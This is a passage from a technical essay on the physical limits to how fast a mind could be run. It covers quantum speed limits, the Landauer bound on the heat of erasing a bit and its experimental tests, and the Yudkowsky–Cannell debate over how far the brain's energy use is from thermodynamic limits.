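Adding parallel parts doesn't raise the total number of operations per second. If Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop spreads its energy over twice as many gates, each gate runs half as fast. A designer who wants serial speed has to concentrate the energy in fewer gates and make the machine smaller. In the most extreme case Lloyd considers, the laptop collapses into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. A signal could then travel around it in about the time one bit takes to flip, so it would compute serially. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and physicists can't tell whether a black hole can compute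 at all without a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have.

Errors would slow the laptop down long before that. It could in principle compute without producing heat, but correcting a mistake means discarding unwanted information, which releases heat. Lloyd calculates that the laptop could remove errors fast enough only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also concludes that such a computer could not put all its resources into serial work. Its quantum states would gradually lose coherence, which causes errors, and information about those errors cannot reach an error-correcting device faster than light.

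### Why Bremermann's limit gives no acceleration factor

A naive way to estimate k is to divide Bremermann's limit, 1.36 × 10^50, by the brain's rate of operation. With about 100 billion neurons, at least a thousand synapses per neuron and about four pulses a second, the brain has at least 4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. The division gives about 3 × 10^35.

At that k, a subjective year would last about 10^-28 seconds. Light would travel about 3 × 10^-20 metres in that time, tens of thousands of times less than the width of a proton, so no two parts of the mind could exchange a signal during the year.

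The division is wrong because it compares throughput instead of serial speed. One kilogram at Bremermann's limit might be able to run 3 × 10^35 minds side by side, each at k = 1. The units also do not match, because a synaptic event involves the movement of a great many molecules, while the limit applies to single changes of a quantum state. A machine might need millions of such changes to reproduce one synaptic event, or it might be able to compute the event's effect with far fewer.

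W. W. Bledsoe, a colleague who discussed the conjecture with Bremermann in 1960, derived a limit that does apply to serial machines. Signals travel quickly between bits packed into a small space, but Bremermann's limit restricts how many bits a gram of matter can make available in a short time. Bledsoe assumed that the machine's material has a density of at most 20 grams per cubic centimetre, slightly denser than gold, and concluded that no computer can fetch information from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds. That would correspond to a k of 10^17 if each millisecond of brain activity took one fetch. But Bledsoe's calculation is for the smallest conceivable machine, which has a memory of two bits. A memory large enough for a mind would take up more space, so signals would take longer to cross it.

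### The limit for ordinary matter

Nearly all the energy in Lloyd's calculation is in the mass of atomic nuclei, where a machine made of solid matter cannot use it. Atoms can exchange only the energy of their outer electrons, which form chemical bonds, without the material falling apart. Physicists measure this energy in electronvolts. For one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, 4E/h gives 9.7 × 10^14 flips per second, or about one per femtosecond.

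Faster switching needs more energy per switch, and Sandberg reports that above 10^15 transitions per second this energy exceeds the bond energies and a molecular computer starts to break up. The exact limit depends on the material. He gives 6 × 10^-19 joules for a bond in diamond, which would correspond to about 3.6 × 10^15 flips per second. Lloyd also estimates about 10^15 operations per second per bit for a computer that works through the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. With one bit on each of the 10^25 nuclei in a kilogram, the total would be 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop.

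Unlike the totals, this ceiling on switching speed limits k. If a machine needs N switchings in a row to reproduce one millisecond of brain activity, and each takes a femtosecond, k is at most 10^12/N. The next table compares this with the limits from signal delay. If signals travel at light speed and the machine keeps a delay ratio of 1, those limits are about 3 million for a 10-centimetre machine and 30 million for a 1-centimetre machine.

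| Switchings in a row per millisecond of brain activity | Largest k from the bond ceiling | Stricter limit, 10 cm machine | Stricter limit, 1 cm machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^9 | Signal delay | Signal delay |
| 100,000 | 10^7 | Signal delay | Bond ceiling |
| 1,000,000 | 10^6 | Bond ceiling | Bond ceiling |

For the larger machine, the two limits are equal at about 330,000 switchings per millisecond. A brain model that updates every microsecond would reach that rate if each update took about 330 sequential switchings. A detailed emulation could plausibly need more, so for a small machine the chemical limit may matter as much as the speed of light.

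Known devices switch much more slowly than the quantum limit allows. According to Sandberg, engineers had demonstrated a transistor by 1999 that switched in 7.8 picoseconds, or 7,800 femtoseconds. A proposed design that uses the electrical forces between electrons in tiny cells would take picoseconds. Drexler's mechanical logic, in which molecular rods slide past one another, would take nanoseconds because its signals move at the speed of sound.

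Exceeding the ceiling would require a different kind of matter. Nuclear reactions have a natural timescale of about 4 × 10^-24 seconds, 250 million times shorter than a femtosecond. Sandberg considers computers made of matter as dense as a neutron star, but nobody knows whether such matter can form structures stable enough to hold information.

### Whether energy really limits computing speed

Researchers have since questioned whether computing always requires a full move to an orthogonal state. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (Nasr, 2026) derives the minimum product of energy and time needed to change the average value of a measured quantity by a given amount. For small changes, this minimum grows with the square of the change. A change a tenth as large as the maximum needs only about 1/230 of the energy-time product of a full change. An analogue machine that worked with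 small changes could therefore change its signals faster on the same energy, though each reading would be harder to distinguish from noise. For changes near the maximum, such as a bit flipping from 0 to 1, the minimum time again approaches h/4E.

Stephen Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) raises a more serious objection. In the usual argument, each logic gate is assumed to move the computer to an orthogonal state, so G gates take at least G times as long as one such move. But Jordan describes a quantum computer that can carry out any number of gates while passing through only about three mutually orthogonal states.

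The machine has one register for data and another that acts as a clock, recording how many gates it has applied. The clock's state is a wave spread over a range of readings about as long as the whole computation, and the wave moves through the readings like a particle along a track. Jordan adds idle steps at both ends. The whole wave starts in the first idle stretch, where no gate has yet acted, and most of it finishes in the last, where every gate has acted. In his worked example, measuring at that point gives the finished result with a probability of at least 88%.

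The wave is so broad that it overlaps with its earlier positions for most of the journey, so it passes through very few orthogonal states. Broad waves also have very little energy. A longer computation allows a broader wave, so the ratio of clock speed to energy grows in proportion to G, without limit. The timing of each gate is highly uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the gates still act in the right order.

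Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, agrees. The theorem still holds for moves between orthogonal states, but it does not imply a universal limit on logic gates. It still applies to conventional computers, in which every gate takes the machine to an orthogonal state.

The construction also does not offer a way to build an arbitrarily fast computer. If the forces between the machine's parts have a fixed strength, a longer computation needs less energy, but the clock speed stays constant in the better of Jordan's two designs and falls in the other. Making the clock faster and faster on a fixed amount of energy would require forces that grow with the length of the computation. Jordan leaves open whether any design could avoid this, and whether a machine with so little energy could withstand noise and manufacturing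 faults.

Jordan suggests that limits on signal speed and on how densely a machine can pack its bits would restore a maximum speed, because neighbouring parts cannot interact before light has had time to travel between them. Atoms in a solid are about 0.2 nanometres apart, and light covers that distance in 7 × 10^-19 seconds, less than a thousandth of the shortest switching time that a chemical bond allows. In ordinary matter, therefore, the strength of the forces limits computation before the speed of light does. With interactions of about one electronvolt, even the better of his designs would apply roughly 10^15 gates per second, close to the ceiling for conventional switches.

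## The minimum heat of erasing a bit

A machine must turn some energy into heat when it erases information, whereas the quantum limit on how fast it can change state requires no heat. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this heat has a minimum, now called the Landauer bound, whatever the design of the memory. The minimum heat per bit is tiny, but the minimum power rises in proportion to the acceleration factor.

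### Deriving the bound

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without any record of what it held. The minimum heat follows in four steps:

1. Before the reset, the cell could be in either of two states. A system with n equally likely states has an entropy of k ln n, so the cell's entropy is k ln 2. (Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and not the acceleration factor.)
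2. After the reset, only one state is possible, and ln 1 is 0. The cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin.
3. By the second law, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Q/T must therefore be at least k ln 2, and Q must be at least kT ln 2.

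The bound is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 kelvins) and 2.9 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvins. A machine at body temperature that gives off one watt can erase at most 3.4 × 10^20 bits per second.

A box with a single gas molecule inside shows where the heat comes from. A partition divides the box, and the molecule stores a 0 if it is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. To reset the box to 0, an operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing it in takes work, which comes to kT ln 2. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all the work ends up in the surroundings as heat.

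### Which operations erase information

*Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) defines an operation as logically reversible if each output can come from only one input. Any other operation loses information and is subject to Landauer's bound on heat.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, so the gate loses information about its inputs. Addition also loses information, since a sum of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. But a machine that keeps one of the two numbers along with the sum erases nothing, because it can recover the other by subtraction.

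The table assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

| Operation | What the machine keeps | Bits lost on average | Minimum heat at 310 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (flips a bit) | The output | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled NOT (flips one bit if a second bit is 1) | Both bits | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to 0 | The output | 1 | 3.0 × 10^-21 J |
| XOR (outputs 1 if the inputs differ) | The output only | 1 | 3.0 × 10^-21 J |
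| AND, OR | The output only | 1.19 | 3.5 × 10^-21 J |

A controlled NOT gate can copy a bit into a blank cell. Applying the gate again clears the copy, so a machine can in principle clear a bit without releasing heat if it still has another record of that bit. An emulation that writes each new brain state over the old one erases information whenever two different old states could have led to the same new one. Reversible computing avoids this by keeping enough information to undo every step.

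### Measuring the bound

The first experimental test came 51 years after Landauer's argument. In *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) used a glass bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water, as a one-bit memory. A laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second created two energy wells 0.9 micrometres apart. The bead represented a 0 when it was in the left well and a 1 when it was in the right. With the barrier between the wells at full height, thermal motion would carry the bead across only about once in 3,000 seconds.

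To reset the memory to 1, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water to drag the bead to the right, and then raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, and they calculated the heat from its motion and the force on it. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. As the cycles became longer, this average levelled off at kT ln 2. Single cycles sometimes released less because the water kicked the bead randomly.

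The resets succeeded at most about 95% of the time, and an unreliable reset has a lower minimum because it leaves some of the information in place. For a success rate r, the minimum is

kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

which is 71% of the full bound at r = 0.95. The experimenters also counted only the heat from dragging the bead, on the reasoning that they changed the barrier slowly enough to add none.

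Later experiments were faster and more precise. *Information and thermodynamics* (2021) describes a memory based on a cantilever, a microscopic strip that bends like a diving board. Erasing it released heat within 1% of the bound in resets as short as 100 milliseconds, whereas the bead needed tens of seconds.

Quantum systems also obey the bound once the theory includes terms for quantum information. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) confirmed this with one trapped ion. In *Cooperative quantum information erasure* (2022), a commercial quantum computer reset many quantum bits at once in about a microsecond, with 99.9% success, using close to kT ln 2 of energy per bit. The experimenters estimated the energy use through remote access to the machine.

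Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, studied a much larger quantum system, two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. They cut the link between the clouds in about two milliseconds and tracked the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds. Treating one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, they tested a generalised Landauer principle, which relates the system's change in entropy and the energy its environment receives to the correlations between system and environment. The measurements matched the theory. However, the experiment did not erase a bit, and the energy term contributed very little, so it provides little evidence about the minimum heat of erasure.

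Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* that erasing a quantum bit has the same ideal minimum heat as erasing an ordinary bit, but that a quantum bit needs more precise control, larger energy gaps and more time to approach it. An ordinary bit consists of many particles, and a machine can reset them all in parallel in a single step, which helps if the machine has to be fast.

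### Why faster erasure costs more

A machine reaches the Landauer bound only if it erases infinitely slowly, so that the memory stays in balance with its surroundings throughout. A faster erasure has to overcome friction. To move a particle a distance d through a fluid in time τ, the machine must push against a drag force proportional to the speed, d/τ. The work is force times distance, so it is proportional to d²/τ, and halving the time doubles the extra heat. The total is approximately

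Q = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is a length of time that depends on the device and the method of erasure.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how small B can be for a memory in which friction dominates. If V is the variance of the particle's starting position and D is its diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly it drifts at random, the smallest possible B lies between V/(2D) and 2V/D. The lower figure applies to very fast erasures, which need only push the particle just past the midpoint between the wells. This is half the distance to the centre of the other well, and because the work depends on the square of the distance, it falls to a quarter.

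In *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, Dago and Bellon (2021) reset a cantilever memory in two stages, each of length τ, and found that B was 2.6 milliseconds. The formula gives 0.693 + 0.026 = 0.72 kT of heat for stages of 100 milliseconds, 4% above the bound, and 0.693 + 0.52 = 1.21 kT for stages of 5 milliseconds, 75% above the bound. The faster erasure takes a twentieth of the time and releases 1.7 times as much heat, so a memory that erased continuously would need 34 times the power.

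At higher speeds the B/τ term dominates. The heat per erasure then grows in proportion to speed, so a given thought would need more energy the faster it ran. The number of erasures per second also grows in proportion to speed, so the power grows with the square of the speed. Running the same hardware a thousand times faster would take a million times the power.

A designer can avoid much of this by making the memory smaller. The friction on a particle in a fluid is proportional to the particle's size, so a particle a tenth as wide that moves a tenth as far would have a B a thousand times shorter.

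Better control also reduces the extra heat. Proesmans and colleagues calculated that the extra heat in three earlier experiments was three to six times the minimum. Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues then reached the minimum in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025). They stored a bit using a half-micrometre particle, controlled it with a laser system that could give the energy landscape almost any shape, and repeated each erasure more than 5,000 times per run. The extra heat matched the theory at several speeds and levels of accuracy.

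Present-day chips give off far more heat than these limits require. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues put the heat per logic operation in silicon circuits at about 1,000 times the bound, and Neuser and colleagues still describe the best chips as orders of magnitude above it. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) suggests that the extra energy needed to operate quickly could explain the gap.

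The 1/τ formula fails for fast resets. A cantilever in air loses little energy to friction, but for the same reason it passes heat slowly to its surroundings. During a fast reset it warms up, and compressing a hotter "gas" takes more work. If no heat escapes during the reset, the cantilever's temperature doubles and the minimum work becomes kT instead of kT ln 2, an increase of 44%.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used machine learning to find efficient ways to reset a simulated cantilever, then tried them on a real one. For resets much longer than two milliseconds, roughly the time the cantilever takes to settle, the extra work followed the 1/τ formula. For shorter resets, it grew more slowly than 1/τ. In resets of about 0.9 milliseconds, the learned method took a quarter as much work as a simple one. It still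 failed once in every 100 to 1,000 attempts, far too often for a computer. The cantilever also stays hot long after a fast reset, so resetting it again immediately would take more work.

Erasure may also have a minimum duration. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, analysed a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle. Their results suggest a minimum of about ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature this is about 25 femtoseconds. A machine that needed 1,000 successive erasures to reproduce one millisecond of brain activity could then run at most 40 million times as fast as the brain, slightly above the limit of 30 million that signal delay sets for a one-centimetre machine.

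Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down*, argue that erasing a bit faster need not produce extra heat. They consider a memory with many quantum states of equal energy, held in a superposition so that they act together. In their model, the extra heat is inversely proportional to the number of states, even when the time allowed stays the same. The calculation assumes that the superposition already exists and survives from one erasure to the next, and it leaves out the energy needed to prepare it.

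### Whether the bound follows from the second law

The derivation treats uncertainty about what a memory cell holds as thermodynamic entropy, the kind that changes when heat flows. The philosopher of physics John Norton rejects this step in *Too Good to be True* (2025). A gas molecule moves among all the states available to it, but a memory cell is useful only because it stays in one. The probabilities assigned to a stored bit describe someone's ignorance, and Norton argues that they generally have no connection with heat.

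Norton's evidence is that the usual erasure procedures create k ln 2 of entropy no matter how likely the cell was to hold a 0. If that probability is 90%, the information formula gives only 0.33k, less than half as much. Norton attributes the entropy to the first step of these procedures, which removes the barrier and lets the particle wander between both halves. But for a cell with two equally large states, Norton's calculation still gives at least k ln 2, so this objection doesn't lower the minimum heat for a computer.

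Norton and John Earman also posed a dilemma in the 1990s. If the argument for Landauer's principle assumes the second law, the principle adds nothing fundamental to physics. If it does not, it needs a new law, and nobody has given independent grounds for one. Charles Bennett, who developed much of the theory of reversible computing, accepted that the principle depends on the second law but defended its value for teaching. If the principle does follow from the second law, it still limits machines as strictly as a new law would.

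Ladyman and three colleagues tried to prove the principle in 2007 by showing that erasing a bit with less heat than the principle requires would violate the second law. Their imaginary engine traps a single molecule in one half of a box and records which half in a memory. It then lets the molecule push a piston into the empty half, which yields kT ln 2 of work. To start again, the engine must reset its memory. If the reset took less than kT ln 2 of work, the engine could indefinitely turn heat from its surroundings into work, violating the second law.

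Norton (2011), in *Waiting for Landauer*, replied that the steps allowed in this proof could break the second law. They would permit a machine to detect which half of its container a molecule is in and move it to the left if it is on the right, erasing the bit without producing heat. Ladyman and Robertson answered that in this procedure the same bit both controls the operation and is changed by it. A legitimate version needs a separate record of where the molecule is, and a machine with that record is resetting known data, which loses no information. Their answer is convincing on this point, but it does not address Norton's objection about thermal noise.

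Norton argues that noise can undo any molecular-scale step unless the step creates enough entropy to keep it going forwards. Myrvold and Norton (2023) give the calculation in *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’ …”*. For completion to be 20 times as likely as reversal, a step must create k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy, which is more than four times the Landauer bound of k ln 2. Computers need much better odds. At 10^15 to 1, the same formula gives about 35k, or 50 times the Landauer figure. If Norton is right, the true minimum heat per step is well above kT ln 2, whether or not the step erases anything.

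The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *Shakin’ All Over* (2020), derives the Landauer bound from statistical mechanics without assuming the second law or ignoring noise. He shows that a machine can reset a bit from one of its two states with arbitrarily little heat, but the average heat over both states must be at least kT ln 2. He also argues that a process can come arbitrarily close to perfect reversibility despite noise.

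In their joint note, Myrvold and Norton agree that their results are compatible because they draw the boundary of the system in different places. Myrvold counts the entropy created in the memory and its surroundings, while Norton also counts the equipment that drives the process. The experiments use Myrvold's narrower boundary. Bérut and colleagues' laser delivered at least 15 milliwatts, or about 0.4 joules in a 27-second cycle, more than 10^20 times the heat they were measuring. The experiments therefore support the bound for the memory itself but cannot show whether the driving equipment could ever be as efficient. For a fast machine, kT ln 2 is best treated as an optimistic minimum.

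### Cooling the machine

The minimum heat is proportional to temperature, so a machine at 3 kelvins could erase a bit with a hundredth of the heat it would release at 300 kelvins. But if its surroundings are at 300 kelvins, a refrigerator has to move that heat out, and even an ideal one needs 99 joules of work for every joule it removes. The surroundings receive all 100 joules. Erasing one bit therefore releases 2.9 × 10^-23 joules inside the machine and 2.9 × 10^-21 joules outside, which is what it would have released at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more work than an ideal one, so the total is higher. A machine in deep space could do without a refrigerator, but a surface at 3 kelvins radiates heat extremely slowly.

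Cooling only the memory does not avoid the minimum heat either. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used a controller to create the two wells of a cantilever memory and to switch between them slightly late each time the cantilever crossed the middle. Each late switch took energy out of the cantilever and cooled it, and erasing a bit then took only 78% of the bound. But the controller has to store which well the cantilever came from, and the measured work leaves out the work needed to clear that record. With a very long delay, the measured work would fall to zero, but clearing the record would take exactly kT ln 2.

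Cooling can greatly increase the energy needed for fast erasure, because the extra heat from friction does not automatically fall with temperature and the refrigerator has to remove it too. Suppose a fast erasure releases 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of extra heat, which doubles the total at room temperature. If friction produces the same amount of heat at 3 kelvins, refrigeration multiplies that heat by 100, and the total becomes about 50 times the total without cooling. Cooling saves energy in fast erasure only if it also reduces friction or other losses by a large factor.

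A colder machine may also have to run more slowly. The minimum erasure time that Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet suggest, ħ/kT, rises from 25 femtoseconds at room temperature to 2.5 picoseconds at 3 kelvins. If reproducing each millisecond of brain activity takes 1,000 erasures in a row, the maximum acceleration factor would fall from 40 million to 400,000.

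## Whether the brain's inefficiency leaves room for a millionfold speedup

The brain gives off far more heat than the Landauer bound seems to require for the work it does. A machine operating close to the bound could do much more of that work on the brain's 20 watts, and a designer could use the extra capacity for speed. Yudkowsky argued in December 2008 that physics should allow a brain to run a million times faster. He made the argument in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might overtake people.

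### The argument of 2008

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors.
2. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.
3. For each synaptic operation, meaning the effect of one pulse at one synapse, neurons release about a million times the minimum heat for a one-bit operation at room temperature.
4. It should therefore be possible to run a brain a million times faster without making it smaller or colder, and without reversible or quantum computing.

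The premise about signals is sound, since light-speed signals would let a brain-sized machine reach a k of about 3 million. The premise about transistors gives a factor of a million only if a single nanosecond step can compute what a neuron does in a millisecond, which is unlikely for a realistic model.

The premise about heat is meant to show that there is enough energy for the speedup. A mind at k = 10^6 performs a million times as many synaptic operations per second, so if each used a millionth of the energy, the machine would still run on 20 watts. Yudkowsky also excludes from the argument the obvious ways to reduce energy use. Cooling the machine lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, shrinking it shortens the wires that must be charged, and making it reversible can avoid much of the erasure.

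Jacob Cannell's critique *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes a later, 2021 version of the claim, in which Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Yudkowsky attributes this inefficiency to the thousands of ions that a neuron must pump across each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient.

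### Checking the premise about heat

The energy per synaptic event is the brain's power divided by the number of events per second. The brain's neuron and synapse counts and its average firing rate imply at least 4 × 10^14 events per second. Cannell assumes about 10^14 in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), and between 10^14 and 10^15 in his earlier essay *Brain Efficiency*.

The table divides 20 watts among these counts and compares the result with kT ln 2 at body temperature, 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. The last four columns give the brain's energy use as a multiple of the minimum, for different numbers of bits erased per event.

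| Events per second | Energy per event | 1 bit | 16 bits | 1,000 bits | 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^-13 J | 67 million | 4.2 million | 67,000 | 670 |
| 4 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^-14 J | 17 million | 1 million | 17,000 | 170 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 J | 6.7 million | 420,000 | 6,700 | 67 |

For one bit per event, Yudkowsky's figure of a million is too low by a factor of 7 to 67. But these figures are calculated as if synapses used all of the brain's power, and some of it goes to long-distance signalling and keeping cells alive. If synapses used a tenth of the power, every ratio would be a tenth as large.

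The number of bits erased matters much more. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits if the machine discards both inputs, so if a synaptic event amounts to one such multiplication, the spare factor is still about a million. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that he expects computers to erase roughly one bit per operation, which also suggests a small number. Another physicist, Jess Riedel, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). But if reproducing a synaptic event takes 100,000 erasures, the spare factor falls to a few hundred or less.

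### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that kT ln 2 is the wrong limit to use because no useful device can work at that energy. He puts the practical minimum at about 1 electronvolt per bit, more than 50 times higher, because thermal noise can push a bit into the wrong state. The probability of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At room temperature, a bit held by 0.02 electronvolts, slightly more than kT ln 2, fails about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about 1% of the time, and at 1 electronvolt less than once in 10^16 switchings. A processor with billions of transistors, each switching up to a billion times a second, needs a failure rate close to that.

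Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and passing a bit from one tile to the next uses the minimum energy again. Reliable signalling then takes about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit for each millimetre of wire, and signalling at a tenth of the voltage takes about 10. Real chip wires use about this much. By his figures, the brain's nerve fibres total about a million kilometres and carry some 10 bits a second each, which gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

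The synapse itself adds a similar amount. Cannell treats a synaptic event as an analogue multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the synapse. An analogue device represents a number by a quantity of charged particles, and random variation in that quantity limits its precision. He calculates that matching 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. At about 0.1 electronvolts per particle, all the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

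Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so on these figures it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. That rules out a millionfold energy saving, so a speedup that large would need more power. He estimates that an equally efficient machine would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. With fixed power, a designer has to trade memory size against speed, and Cannell thinks brains are slow because a large memory is more useful than a fast one.

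Cannell's follow-up essay shows how much the answer depends on which minimum energy is used for comparison. At 10 watts and 10^14 events per second, each event uses about 600,000 electronvolts. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would reduce that to about 0.6 electronvolts, which Cannell rounds to 1 and considers too little for what a synapse does. But 0.6 electronvolts is still more than 30 times kT ln 2, the minimum for one bit. Cannell's numbers therefore support Yudkowsky's premise as worded, since it compares a synaptic operation with that minimum.

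*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* offers two readings of the claim. Yudkowsky might mean that a practical design could beat the brain by a factor of a million without giving up anything else, which Cannell says is mistaken. Or he might mean only that the brain is far from the limit for hypothetical reversible computers, which Cannell accepts. The 2008 wording fits neither reading well, because it excludes reversible computing and compares the brain with the bound on erasure. That bound limits irreversible operations but doesn't establish whether anyone could build a device that reaches it.

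### The reply and what Cannell conceded

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil answered Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). The reply covers only what thermodynamics forbids, not what engineers can build.

On switching, DaemonicSigil points out that the energy holding a bit in place need not all turn into heat when the machine erases the bit. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, for the link between reliability and energy. But Frank assumes there that the device discards all the energy, and he explains in the next part of the paper that it can recover some. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, even if the erasure almost never fails.

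In the theory of imperfect resets, too, the minimum average heat approaches kT ln 2 as the success rate approaches 100%, and rises no further. Cannell objected, in a comment on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that such results average over many bits and do not show that a machine can reliably erase one particular bit at one particular time. But the average determines a machine's power, so the objection does not restore the higher minimum. Norton's argument about noise might restore it, since it can also give about 50 times the Landauer figure, but that total includes the equipment driving the process.

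Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) distinguishes logical from thermodynamic reversibility. Erasing a bit is logically irreversible, but a machine can still do it in a thermodynamically reversible way, wasting no energy beyond the minimum that erasure requires, provided it works slowly enough. Yudkowsky excludes logically reversible computing, but his factor of a million still assumes operations that waste almost no energy.

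On wires, DaemonicSigil objects that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy by stopping it. Light and superconducting wires also carry signals with little loss. Cannell had dismissed both as impractical inside a chip. He considered the wavelength of light too long, and superconductors even less practical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replies that this is an engineering forecast, which a third kind of low-loss wire would overturn.

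The tile model was rejected in a public contest over Cannell's claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the result, with prizes of $150 each for DaemonicSigil and three others. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, considered a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long. If the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring stretches never hold different values, so none overwrites an old bit with a new one, and the Landauer bound does not apply to each stretch.

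Another winner, Ege Erdil, had suggested testing the model on a real cable, and a contestant calculated the losses for 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. About nine-tenths of a one-watt input turns to heat along the way. The cable can still carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Such cable is far too thick to wire a brain-sized machine, but the result disproves a minimum that was supposed to hold for every wire that isn't superconducting.

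Cannell took his model's match with real chip wires as evidence for it, but ordinary circuit theory gives the same number. The energy needed to charge a wire is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre for wires on chips. At 1 volt, the energy is therefore 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, exactly Cannell's figure. At 0.1 volts it is 1 femtojoule, a tenth of what he predicts. The contest's organiser, who claimed no expertise, came to think the tile model was probably invalid but still found much of Cannell's account of design trade-offs sensible.

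The disagreement over synapses is harder to settle. DaemonicSigil notes that a machine need not multiply in analogue form, and that the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Cannell replied to critics that a synapse also stores its own strength, adjusts it as the brain learns and decodes the timing of pulses. He estimates that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same. At 1 electronvolt per transistor, and ten times as much for wiring, the circuit would use between 100,000 and a million electronvolts. The brain uses about 300,000 for each synaptic event, so by this estimate it is already at the limit.

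This calculation gives the resources needed to imitate a synapse with conventional circuits, but a mind may not need everything a synapse does. Other participants in the debate argued that engineers can often remove large parts of an artificial neural network without changing its behaviour much. Nobody knows how far one could simplify a brain in the same way, so the number of bits per event remains uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

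Cannell said his claim had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggests something much stronger, he agreed that this was fair and that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". He did not withdraw the claim that the brain is close to those limits.

### How far chips are from the bound

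Estimates for chips differ for much the same reason. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates that there is room for about a 3-million-fold improvement (6.5 orders of magnitude). Ho and two colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, find room for about a 200-fold improvement.

Davidson and colleagues start from the Landauer bound, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases about 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to cover intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for the chips of early 2025. They describe the estimate as rough. It leaves out the extra energy needed for reliability, wiring and speed, and it assumes a machine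 that erases only the bits the arithmetic requires.

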